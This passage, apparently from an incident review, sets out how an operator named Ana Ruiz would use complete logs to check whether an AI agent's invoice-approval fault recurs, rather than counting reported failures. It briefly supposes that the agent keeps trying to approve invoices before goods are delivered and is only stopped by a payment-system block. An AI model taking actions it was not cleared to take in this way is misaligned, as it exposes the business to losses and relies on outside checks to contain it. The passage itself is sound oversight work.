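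The total number of reported failures is a poor measure of success, because it can rise when people become better at noticing failures. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare* recommends checking whether similar events recur. An operator with complete logs can do this without waiting for reports. On 30 June, Ana Ruiz would compare every goods invoice approved since the repair with the delivery records, and report how many approvals were wrong out of the total. She would also count the attempts that the payment system blocked. If the agent is still trying to approve invoices too early, the block has prevented the losses, but the agent still has the fault.
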